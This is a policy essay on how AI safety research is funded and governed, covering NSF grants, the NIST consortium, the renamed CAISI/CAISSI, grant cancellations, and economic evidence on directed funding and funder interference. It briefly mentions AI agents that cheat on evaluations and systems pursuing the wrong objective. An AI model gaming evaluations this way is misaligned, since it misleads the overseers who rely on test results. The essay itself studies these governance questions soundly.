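NSF had no shortlisting stage. Every team wrote a project description of up to 15 pages, and NSF usually sends a proposal to between three and ten outside experts. Losing teams did more work than the Alignment Project's short outlines required, but independent experts read their full proposals before anyone rejected them. NSF also sent unsuccessful applicants the full text of the reviews and an explanation of the decision, which the Alignment Project did not offer. Proposals to a similar call today might get fewer reviews, because NSF has since lowered its minimum number of reviewers.

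### What NSF asked for

Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and test the claim. A team working on delivery drones, for example, might define safety as staying five metres from people, assume a maximum wind speed, and measure how often the drone came too close. NSF also wanted work on failures that are harder to notice than a crash, such as a system being overconfident in unfamiliar conditions or competently pursuing the wrong objective.

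NSF excluded projects that made a system safer only by making it more accurate. Accepting them would have let almost any machine learning group apply. NSF also excluded defence against attackers, which is one of AI Forge's three original fields. A team that studied both accidents and attacks would have had to leave out its work on attacks.

NSF conceded that proving a system safe for every possible input might be "difficult, if not impossible", so it accepted evidence of how safe a system was. But applicants had to show that their techniques would achieve the safety they specified. Someone who wanted to show that no useful guarantee was possible would have struggled to write an eligible proposal. AI Forge's first challenges are also based on the assumption that teams can succeed, though NSF gave its applicants much more freedom to choose what to guarantee.

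NSF offered grants of up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. The larger grant averages at most $375,000 a year, a quarter of what an AI Forge team can spend in twelve months, but it lasts for most of a doctorate. NSF planned nine awards a year. It made 11 in the first round, according to ExecutiveGov, and valued them at $10.9 million in total, or about $990,000 each. One project used distributional reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the range of possible outcomes instead of only the average. Such a system can learn to avoid an action that usually works but occasionally ends in disaster.

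The call gave neither NSF nor the donors a right to review papers before publication. Each team must also write a report on its outcomes for the public. NSF posts the report on a government website exactly as the team submits it, so a team could report there that its safety method failed.

### TRAILS: one large award, many small ones

In May 2023 NSF and NIST also backed TRAILS, a university institute for research on trustworthy AI in law and society, with a $20 million award (Ventsias 2023, *UMD to Lead New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI*). The University of Maryland leads the institute, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell as partners.

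The founders of TRAILS wanted AI development to focus more on ethics, human rights and communities that had been neglected, according to the institute's *NIST Partners with NSF on New Institute for Trustworthy AI*. Their methods include participatory design, in which people affected by a system help to design it. They also planned to study whether current technical solutions deserve people's trust and which policies could keep AI trustworthy. This research could conclude that people should not trust a particular system.

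TRAILS runs its own small grant competitions. In the fourth round it gave just over $515,000 to five teams, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000, according to the University of Maryland. A professor with an unusual idea can apply to the institute without first persuading a federal official. But the whole institute depends on one large award. If NSF cancelled it, researchers at four universities would lose their funding at once, whereas cancelling one of the 11 safety grants would leave the other ten.

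The new topics include making autonomous drones safer, measuring how people express trust in AI and helping local governments with AI policy. They sound less political than the founders' aims, which may mean the institute has become more cautious. Five small grants are weak evidence of that, though, and research on trust was always part of its purpose.

### Seven changes since January 2025

The changes below affected different parts of the funding system. A cancelled grant can end a student's project, while a new name may only irritate researchers.

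| Date | Decision | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | NIST revises its consortium's agreement | Wording and topics |
| By late April 2025 | NSF cancels more than 400 grants | Continuity |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes US CAISI | Name and topics |
| August 2025 | Trump orders political oversight of grants | Selection and continuity |
| May 2026 | OMB proposes a rule to carry out that order | Selection and continuity, once final |
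| May 2026 | NIST renames and reorganises its consortium | Wording and topics |
| Autumn 2026 | US CAISI becomes CAISSI, and the White House moves to supervise it more closely | Name and control |

### A consortium that paid nobody

NIST announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023. It had about 200 members at launch and later more than 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members gave different reasons for joining in statements that NIST published. A healthcare alliance hoped to make medical AI safe for patients, and the software company Alteryx wanted to put its commitment to "responsible AI" into practice.

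Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory may share staff, equipment and facilities with a partner but may not give it money. A professor who joined one of the consortium's working groups therefore needed a salary from somewhere else. NIST brought people together to agree on common tests and guidelines, which they might otherwise have developed in incompatible ways. This gives NIST influence over research even without a grant budget, because a company that adopts a standard will usually test for whatever the standard covers.

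In March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, according to a WIRED report reposted as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and dropped work on tools that help people detect deepfakes by verifying where content came from and labeling synthetic content.

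Removing a task can stop research, though removing a phrase from a list of skills need not. The new priority is a legitimate subject, since a researcher can ask a model the same political question in several ways and measure whether the answers favour one side. But NIST asked members to reduce the bias before they had established how much there was, so a finding of very little bias would be useful but would not fit the instruction. The revision also removed the reference to fairness, which suggested that NIST was less interested in whether systems treat groups of people differently, even as it asked for more work on political bias.

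NIST was more conciliatory in public in May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption while continuing some earlier work. It attributed the change to one of Trump's executive orders and the AI Action Plan. Some of the older subjects appear in the new programme under different names. One of the six task groups, run with IARPA, covers "bias effects", misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack. But that group is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models, so it might not suit a researcher who studies how misinformation affects voters.

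Another group, on chemical and biological security, is "restarting". NIST did not explain why this safety work had stopped.

Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A university could refuse without losing salary funding, because NIST had no grants to withdraw, but it would lose its part in drafting the standards. NIST accepts new members with relevant technical abilities in the order they apply, which makes it harder to pick members for their politics.

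### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

The consortium took its first name from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST in November 2023. Fortune (2025) reported fears in February that layoffs would gut the institute, although Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had recently praised NIST's AI scientists to the Senate. Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

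SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, reported that US CAISI became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The centre works through voluntary agreements with companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current duties, which include testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Read strictly, that phrase excludes dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, which academic safety researchers often study. The centre has not always read it strictly, since its staff have also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

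The centre's other duties worry me more. It has to test American systems for danger while also resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of them and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Suppose its testers found that an American model gave more help to someone trying to build a bomb than a Chinese rival did. Foreign regulators would quickly cite the report, so an official responsible for all these duties would have a reason to delay it, even if nobody from the company complained.

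In 2026 the centre also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left within days of his appointment in April, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, the Washington Post reported. His successor, Chris Fall, stayed for about three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge temporarily. A recent job at a company the centre tests is a conflict of interest, but the centre could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such experience would leave few candidates who know how companies build AI models.

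In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and the centre became CAISSI. As *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware) pointed out, researchers already use that term for AI that surpasses people at every mental task, so official documents may now confuse them. The order did not in itself change what the centre tests.

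A change in who supervises the centre could affect its results. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that the centre's findings might be altered or played down to please the industry. Supporters thought closer ties might bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

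The Associated Press also reported, too broadly, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST has since listed new guidance from CAISSI on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But Congress's complaint in August was about reports on how safely particular systems performed. Academics can write general guidance themselves, but they usually can't repeat a government test that depends on a company's private agreement to provide access, so they lose information when the results aren't published.

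### Cancelled grants in court

Officials outside NSF also cancelled grants in 2025, including some under two executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.

Researchers have partly won in court. In *Trump v. Thakur*, a district judge blocked terminations made under the two DEI orders, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction because the terminations discriminated against particular viewpoints. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). The injunction remains in force, but the Court's refusal does not settle the law nationally. Another appeals court has lifted a different injunction against the same two orders.

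The ruling would help some AI researchers much more than others. If NSF cancelled a Californian university's grant for studying whether hiring software disadvantages black applicants, and called the work DEI, the research team could argue in a district court that the government was punishing a viewpoint. If NSF also cancelled the university's grant for studying how a model represents facts internally, and said only that its priorities had changed, that team would have no obvious free-speech claim. It would probably have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which normally awards money and does not restore grants. The team with the less political project would therefore have weaker protection, and its students might leave before it received any compensation.

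### Who should control the money?

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", that requires agencies to designate senior appointees, such as officials chosen by the president, to oversee grants. The order also requires the Office of Management and Budget to let agencies end discretionary grants "for convenience", which means the government can cancel work it no longer wants, as it already can under procurement contracts.

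OMB then proposed a rule that would let an agency end an award that did not serve the agency's priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A team that had done what it promised could therefore lose its funding because the priorities had changed. Any four-year project spans a presidential election, so this could happen to most long awards, even if no official had read their results.

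Agencies could also suspend an award for up to 90 days whenever they thought it was in their interest, according to another firm, Akin Gump. A four-year, $1.5 million project spends about $31,000 a month, so its university would have to find roughly $94,000 to keep paying everyone during a full suspension. Rich universities could do this fairly easily, but others might have to lay people off before the agency reached a decision.

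Trump presented his order as a way to improve grantmaking and end waste. The best argument for it is that voters can remove a president but not a panel of professors, and that professors have an interest in funding their own fields. NSF's safety programme supports this argument because a private charity helped set its goals. An elected government may reasonably want to decide for itself which risks public money should address.

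Scientists objected that appointees would override expertise. In *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants* (Seger 2025), Yvette Seger, who works for a federation of American biological research societies, called the order an attempt to subvert peer review. Vergano (2026) reported in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* that OMB's proposal would make the review of research grants opaque. Rejected applicants who receive expert reviews can check them for mistakes, but they would learn much less from an appointee's unexplained refusal.

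The coalition that wrote to Congress in November 2026, which includes the Association of American Universities, answered the democratic argument by pointing out that Congress is elected too and decides how to spend public money. It complained that agencies were getting round the delay Congress had imposed on OMB, and that this weakens Congress "regardless of which party controls the executive branch". According to Inside Higher Ed, the Education Department had joined NSF in proposing a rule like OMB's, and NASA and three other departments had tried to adopt parts of it.

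The public response was large, though the counts differ. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million responses and threats to sue, while Inside Higher Ed reported at least 164,000 comments. Many responses may have been copies of the same letter.

The democratic argument justifies letting elected politicians choose subjects and budgets. It is a much weaker argument for letting appointees approve individual projects or stop them halfway, because voters will never hear about most of those decisions and can't hold anyone responsible for them.

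### How much AI safety research has suffered

The best-documented effects of changing political priorities on AI safety are at NIST, where the consortium lost some of its tasks and one group paused its work. TRAILS is still making grants. GrantEngine, a commercial grants database, lists a project from NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy as running until July 2027. The project's researchers are testing their methods on small self-driving vehicles.

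Those safety grants have some protection because NSF funds them as standard grants, committing the whole sum at the start. A cut to next year's budget therefore does not reduce them, but a termination would cut off the unspent money, because universities draw the funds only as they spend them.

Researchers may also be avoiding topics they expect officials to dislike, but the evidence is indirect. NSF now attaches conditions about DEI and other federal priorities to its grants, and some federal certifications cover a whole university, according to Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*. A false certification can lead to a fraud case, so a cautious university lawyer might advise against a project on AI fairness even if it is legal. Comparing the number of AI fairness proposals before and after 2025 would show whether researchers are avoiding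 the topic.

NSF took its last proposals for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call in January 2024 and has since archived the call. It now works on AI safety with DARPA through AI Forge, whose published selection steps do not include NSF's merit review. This large change in who selects projects came from the AI Action Plan, not from the order on grants.

NSF may have to wait to start another programme of its own. In September 2026 Congress passed only a temporary funding measure, the same law that holds back OMB's rule. Temporary measures usually keep agencies near the previous year's spending and stop them from starting anything new.

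## What studies have measured about directed funding

Governments that redirect research money usually assume that researchers will move to the topics it funds. Economists have tested this assumption in medicine and energy, where funders keep records of both accepted and rejected proposals. The capture of researchers by their funders is harder to study because funders rarely record their attempts to delay a paper, so most of the evidence comes from asking researchers.

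### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, mostly supports investigator-initiated research, in which applicants choose the questions. It also issues directed calls on narrow subjects such as brain tumours in children, typically setting aside $2 million to $3 million for each. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to persuade a scientist to move away from familiar work.

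He paired every scientist who might have applied with every call, 20.2 million pairs in all, and found that only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. An algorithm measured how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms that appeared in both. In one version of the model, a call attracted 17.5 more applications per 10,000 scientists when it was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) closer to their past work, but only about four more when its budget was one standard deviation larger. Comparing the two effects gives an estimate of how much extra money makes up for a less familiar subject.

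Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. She could test a dengue vaccine in monkeys next, or move about one standard deviation further from that work and develop a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimates that she would need about four times the expected funding to find the second project equally attractive, even though most people would see little difference between the two. An early version of his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the difference as $1 million a year. If quadrupling the funding adds $1 million, she would need about $1.33 million a year for the second project, compared with $333,000 for the first.

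These are expected sums, the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. Larger changes in research cost more, and Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a 30 per cent change in a scientist's research would take about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. But in their first year the NIH's targeted awards were only about 9 per cent larger than its ordinary awards in the same research area. A premium that small will mostly attract scientists who already work on similar topics. Scientists whose work was most similar to a call's topic were far more likely to apply than even those at the 80th percentile of similarity, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

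The calls changed what the winners studied. Myers separated the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the call's objectives, but both effects faded after four to five years. A government that wants a lasting change may do better to fund doctoral students, who are less established in a specialism.

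Myers found that more productive scientists tended to apply for directed calls, so the calls may still be worth their cost. His estimate of that cost may also be too high. NIH staff told him that they often used calls to fill gaps in the agency's research, and scientists may have avoided some of those subjects for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Congress also influences the calls, but it tends to request research on subjects that scientists find promising, which would make the estimate too low. Officials can also moderate these requests. For example, when Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous pathogens.

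### What longer and freer awards do

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit that gives scientists much more freedom than the NIH does. The institute appoints scientists and lets them change direction whenever they like.

| | Howard Hughes | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | People | Projects |
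| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Attitude to early failure | Tolerant at the first review | Unforgiving at renewal |
| Feedback | Detailed, with annual meetings | Comments of varying quality on applications |

The team compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed money from the NIH or elsewhere. Dropping people with no good match left 69 appointees and 348 prizewinners. The team gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the appointees, then compared how much each group's output changed.

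Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39 per cent and papers among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Appointees also published 35 per cent more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before. The keywords on their papers changed more over time, which suggests that they moved into new subjects. If the jury had merely picked rising stars, that would explain the successes but not the extra flops.

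The jury may still have spotted scientists who were about to become more adventurous. Appointees also had larger budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Even if the estimates are right, they apply to an exceptional group and may not hold for ordinary professors.

The two groups' output was similar for about three years, and the appointees pulled ahead only after four or five. A sponsor that judged them after twelve months, as AI Forge does with its teams, would have seen no benefit from giving them freedom. The institute ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 per cent of the remainder at the second, but it gave those scientists two more years of funding while they looked for other support. The Pentagon gave Minerva's researchers no such period when it cancelled their grants.

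Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, presented a nationally representative sample of academics with hypothetical grants of randomly varied length and size. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on those without tenure. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Respondents had nothing at stake, so real applicants might behave differently, but the results suggest that longer awards from a consortium would encourage only tenured professors to take more risks.

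### How programme directors use their discretion

ARPA-E, the energy department's counterpart to DARPA, asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its programme directors disregard the scores. This let Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney compare the directors' choices with those a panel might have made. Their paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each.

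For each programme, the study identified which proposals would have won if the agency had funded those with the highest average scores. One battery programme chose nine of 74 proposals, so the study counted any winner outside the nine best scores as a project funded because of the director. By this measure, 55 per cent of the 165 completed projects would not have been funded on scores alone.

The ARPA-E directors still paid attention to reviewers, since each extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. But they gave more weight to a high score from one reviewer than to a low score from another. A panel's average would rank a proposal with scores of five, three and one equal to a proposal with three threes, but an ARPA-E director would be more likely to fund the first.

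The projects that ARPA-E's directors chose despite lower scores did about as well as the other funded projects in producing papers, patents and signs of commercial interest. These were early results, and about a quarter of all projects had produced none of the three. Goldstein and Kearney had no results for the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, so they could not tell whether the directors had passed over better projects. The paper discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

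ARPA-E's directors can also recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). A study of how projects are selected can't show whether directors use that power fairly. Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney think the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on young technologies in fields where the existing innovation system is inefficient. AI safety arguably fits that description.

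### Pressure over results

The most direct evidence of capture comes from public health. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had tested ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking and drug use. The survey covered 208 published trials found through Cochrane reviews, which gather the evidence on a medical question, and researchers replied about 104 of them.

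Of the 98 researchers who answered questions about interference, 18 reported at least one of seven kinds. Nine said a funder had been reluctant to publish results it considered unfavourable, six said a funder had asked them to alter their conclusions, and five said a funder had delayed releasing the findings until a better time, such as after an election.

Researchers funded by government bodies with other main duties, such as health departments or local councils, reported the most interference, at 28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for those with grants from government research agencies. The two percentages are based on only 14 reports of interference, so the difference could easily be chance. A survey would need about 340 trials from each type of funder to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the difference is real, it would fit the idea that officials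 interfere more when a result concerns their own programme. The two types of funder resemble a mission agency such as DARPA and a general science funder such as NSF.

The overall figure of 18 per cent is also uncertain. If none of the people who didn't reply had experienced interference, the true rate would be 9 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 59 per cent. McCrabb and colleagues think 18 per cent is too low because the survey missed trials that funders had suppressed completely, and some researchers may have been afraid to answer honestly. Researchers with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply, which would make the figure too high. The survey did not establish whether a "reluctant" funder tried to block a paper or only complained about it.

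Other surveys have produced similar figures, though they covered several years of work instead of a single trial. In 2006, 21 per cent of Australian public health researchers said a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in the previous five and a half years. In 2015, 24 per cent of Canadian federal scientists said someone had asked them to leave findings out of a report. McCrabb and colleagues also cite a British inquiry led by a retired judge, Stephen Sedley. It found that Parliament had made a decision about minimum alcohol prices without important findings because the Department of Health had deliberately delayed their publication.

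Evidence about company funding comes mainly from comparing papers' conclusions. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, guidance for writing medical papers, cites an analysis of drug trials in which the odds of recommending the experimental drug were 5.3 times higher when a for-profit organisation had paid for the trial. If 20 per cent of other trials recommended the drug, those odds would mean that about 57 per cent of the company-funded trials did. The analysis allowed for how well each drug had worked, so better drugs alone do not explain the gap.

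None of the industry-funded researchers in the public health survey reported interference. The survey may have included too few of them to detect any, and they were testing health programmes, not drugs. A company may also have no need to interfere if it has already chosen researchers whose judgement it likes.

### Selection effects and influence

When funded researchers reach conclusions that suit their funder, the money may have changed them, or the funder may have picked people who already agreed with it (a selection effect).

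A funder's choice of grantees can produce a large gap between the findings of funded and unfunded research, even if no researcher changes their views. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, half are optimists about a safety method and half are sceptics. Optimists report that the method works in 70 per cent of their papers and sceptics in 30 per cent, because they choose different tests. A funder gives grants to 80 optimists and 20 sceptics and does not interfere with their work. About 62 per cent of the funded papers will favour the method, compared with 49 per cent of the unfunded ones. A critic who saw only those totals might wrongly conclude that the funder had pressured its grantees.

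A firm right to publish would stop a funder from suppressing sceptics' results, but it would not get more sceptics funded. That would require different reviewers or a broader call for proposals. Rejecting sceptics because of their likely findings is itself capture. A funder that picks optimists because they wrote better proposals has done nothing wrong, but readers should still know that most of the papers come from one side.

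Researchers can better separate the effect of funding from the funder's choice of recipients when they know what people thought before they received the money. Azoulay and colleagues used scientists' earlier work to do this, and Myers used budget limits unrelated to a proposal's quality. Neither method was designed to test whether scientists came to view their funder more favorably. Surveys that cover only grantees, such as the National Academies' survey of Minerva's researchers, can't separate the two.

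### Self-censorship

Researchers can also avoid a subject or soften a conclusion before any funder asks them to. A survey about interference will miss this, because a scientist who dropped a finding because they expected trouble could truthfully report that no funder had intervened.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH, whose reviewers advised him to drop the third because they thought it would fail. He spent most of his grant on it anyway, and by his own account would have lost his funding if it had failed. The project led to a Nobel Prize in 2007. A more cautious scientist would have taken the advice, and there would be no record of the loss to medicine.

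Many biomedical researchers complain that the NIH's panels push them towards safe work. Azoulay and colleagues found some support for this. Howard Hughes scientists, who could do without an NIH grant, submitted fewer applications to the agency than the prizewinners they were compared with, and reviewers gave those applications worse scores. The panels may have disliked their bolder ideas, or the scientists may have put less effort into their applications. Researchers who fear embarrassing a minister may also choose safer work, but the NIH evidence concerns only scientific risk.

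A count of AI fairness proposals before and after 2025 would be better evidence of political self-censorship if it also covered a similar field that had not become politically sensitive. If fairness researchers dropped their subject or began describing it more vaguely, and researchers in the other field did not, politics would be a likely cause. Counting published papers instead would take longer and would miss projects that researchers gave up before applying.

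### From medicine and energy to AI safety

Changing subjects probably costs less in AI safety than in biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. An AI researcher can often use the same computers for a new problem, and AI Forge supplies computing on top of its awards. But learning a new subject still takes time. If, for illustration, a team had a one-in-ten chance of winning AI Forge's $1.5 million, its application would be worth $150,000 on average. Even at a tenth of the cost in medicine, a 30 per cent change of direction would take an expected $400,000. AI Forge is therefore likely to attract mainly people who already study something close to its challenges.

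This makes selection effects more likely. Sponsors may have less influence on what academics study than on which academics can afford to hire students. Researchers who doubt that a problem is solvable may also not apply to a call for proposals that assumes it is, rather than change their minds.

The evidence on long awards applies better to interpretability than to tests of current AI models, because interpretability is more like the biology that Azoulay and colleagues studied.

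ARPA-E's battery programme aimed for a cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200, so critics and supporters could agree on whether a team had succeeded. Safety funders have no equivalent number for whether an AI system will stay under human control, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a programme director's judgement. Patents and commercial interest are also poor measures of safety research, because a team that proved a military AI system was unfit for use might produce neither.

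The public health evidence applies best to capture, because a health department that funds a trial of its own programme is in much the same position as a military agency that funds a test of its own AI system. But interference could do more lasting damage in AI safety. If a health department suppresses a trial of an anti-smoking programme, another team can run its own trial, whereas outsiders can rarely repeat a test inside a company's private model.

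To establish whether funding changes the conclusions of AI safety research, a study would need to compare funded researchers with unfunded ones who have similar views and abilities, because an association between funder and conclusions could have other causes. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 teams and funded 60, so independent researchers could compare the topics and conclusions of those 60 teams with those of the other 41, both before and after the decision. This comparison would leave out people whom UK AISI had turned down earlier or who had never applied, and with so few teams it could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Combining several funding rounds would allow researchers to detect smaller differences. Funders would have to keep their review scores and let outsiders analyse them, as ARPA-E did for Goldstein and Kearney after removing the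 applicants' identities.

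## The designs compared, and one consortium worked through

A government funding AI safety research has to judge a design mainly by its rules until researchers can compare funded teams with rejected ones. The table compares nine programmes at the seven points where a funder can influence research. "None" means that the published rules contain no control at that point, and "not public" means that the programme has not released its terms. A dash means no finding either way, so a control may still exist.

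| Programme | Questions | Applicants | Selection | Contract | Models and computing | Control over papers | Renewal and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Agencies and AI companies | One abstract per university | Council, members not public | Not public | Sponsors provide; suppliers' terms not public | Not public | Twelve months, then a new competition |
| JUMP 2.0 | SRC and DARPA | A quarter of each team new to SRC | Companies and DARPA | Members get free licences | – | 60 days' notice, up to 30 more | Up to five years; sponsors can redirect midway |
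| Minerva | Defence officials | Any nationality | Defence officials, after a panel | Grants, some with military ethics review | – | None, by public promise | Cancelled in 2025 with work under way |
| NSF safety grants | NSF, with donors' help | Donors' staff excluded | NSF, after outside review | Whole sum committed at the start | – | None in the call | Three or four years; call now archived |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI, with room for other topics | Any country, any number of proposals | Panel and board; funders may score | Depends on the funder | Companies provide; their terms not public | Depends on the funder | Usually 6 to 24 months; no second round yet |
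| Safeguarded AI | Programme director | Varies by call | Programme director | ARIA must approve changes | – | – | Calls can end suddenly; existing projects continue |
| CSE's community | CSE | One member must qualify for top clearance | CSE, before and after outside review | Some classified work | – | CSE may review; no fixed deadline | Four years; may end if CSE withdraws |
| CIFAR | Government sets the general subject | – | CIFAR | – | – | – | Two years for networks |
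| Turing Institute | The institute, under ministerial pressure | – | The institute | Core grant with conditions | – | – | Core grant to 2029, with a midterm review |

### What the designs have in common

Sponsors or their officials write the research questions in almost every programme. In AI Forge, JUMP 2.0, Minerva and CSE's community, they also make the final choice of projects, so a researcher who disagrees with the agenda has to persuade the people who set it. NSF kept its private donors out of the vote, but still wrote the call and chose the winners itself.

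Minerva protected researchers' freedom to publish much better than their freedom to choose topics. The same is true of JUMP 2.0, because SRC's terms limit how long sponsors can delay a paper, but companies and DARPA decide what the centres work on. The Alignment Project is weaker on publication than on topics. It accepts ideas that UK AISI had not thought of, but a team may not know how freely it can publish until it sees its funder's agreement.

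Other programmes protect a project while it lasts but not the team's next application. NSF committed the whole sum for each safety grant and then archived the call. ARIA let existing projects finish after it changed direction. But its standard grant agreement and its agreement for basic research both bar a team from changing its project without written permission, even if the team finds a better question halfway through.

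Companies' control over their models is the least documented point. According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project can offer credits for general cloud computing and for using models through their makers' own services. AI Forge offers something similar. Neither has published a promise that a company will keep its model available to a team whose results it dislikes.

### The Federation's plan

Kraprayoon's 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists also proposed a research consortium led jointly by DARPA and NSF. The government would direct the consortium and pay for its staff and administration. Companies would contribute models, computing credits and engineers, and universities would contribute researchers and facilities. AI Forge divides the work in much the same way.

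Companies would get early access to the results, full commercial rights and publicly funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges". The offer is attractive, and researchers need the companies' models. But a researcher whose role is to help a company deploy its product is in a poor position to conclude that the company should not deploy it.

The memo proposes no rules on publication, conflicts of interest or research that criticises a member. A short policy proposal can leave such details for later, but Kraprayoon also wants the consortium to use "other transactions", flexible agreements exempt from many of the usual federal contract rules. These would save time but leave the consortium to write most of its own protections.

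### What the safeguards cost

The evidence for the following safeguards is mostly indirect, so the case for each depends on how researchers and sponsors would probably respond.

Having academics help write the agenda would make it harder for sponsors to exclude a question just because no sponsor wants it answered. But the academics would have interests of their own and would learn the questions before their rivals. Barring them from applying would solve this but would discourage active researchers from taking part. A better rule would let them apply, bar them from reviewing proposals on questions they wrote, and give everyone a month to comment on a draft agenda. DARPA replaces its list every six months, so a month's delay would take up a sixth of the time each list is in force, compared with a twelfth for a yearly list. Kraprayoon's suggestion of an annual survey of progress and priorities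 would fit a yearly schedule.

Reserving a share of the funding for investigator-initiated research would support work on questions that nobody on the agenda board had considered. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for supporting work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped improving. Some of this research will be useless to the sponsors, but Myers's work suggests that many of these researchers would not have moved to the sponsors' topics anyway, so the sponsors would lose less than it seems. A minister who needs savings will probably look to cut this share first, so the founding agreement should fix its size.

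Outside reviewers are hard to find in a small field. Suppose there are 100 suitable people and each of four company sponsors has ties to a different 15. Excluding everyone with any tie would leave only 40 reviewers. Excluding people only from proposals that affect the company they are tied to would leave 85 for most of those proposals. The hub should publish its reviewers' ties so that outsiders can check whether it followed the exclusion rule. Some good reviewers will refuse to disclose their income, and others will worry about complaints from losing applicants. The hub could ease that worry by naming its reviewers once a year without revealing who read which proposal.

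Removing the sponsors' veto over papers is the cheapest safeguard, but a company that cannot block a paper may offer the consortium an older model or none at all. A short delay in publishing dangerous details is a reasonable concession, provided that every sponsor signs the same terms. In the Alignment Project, DSIT, the department that the UK AI Security Institute belongs to, warns that other funders' agreements may have different terms. According to the institute's *How to apply*, a successful team has one week to sign DSIT's standard agreement and can't negotiate it.

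Several funders help only if their decisions are reasonably independent. Suppose two agencies each have a 20 per cent chance of abandoning a subject in a given year. If they decide separately, the chance that both abandon it is 4 per cent, but if they answer to the same minister, it could be close to 20 per cent. Extra funders also bring extra forms and make it harder to know who is responsible for a refusal. OpenAI avoided some of these problems by contributing money through the Alignment Project's existing selection process, and a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helped to administer the grant. A consortium could require all its companies to contribute this way.

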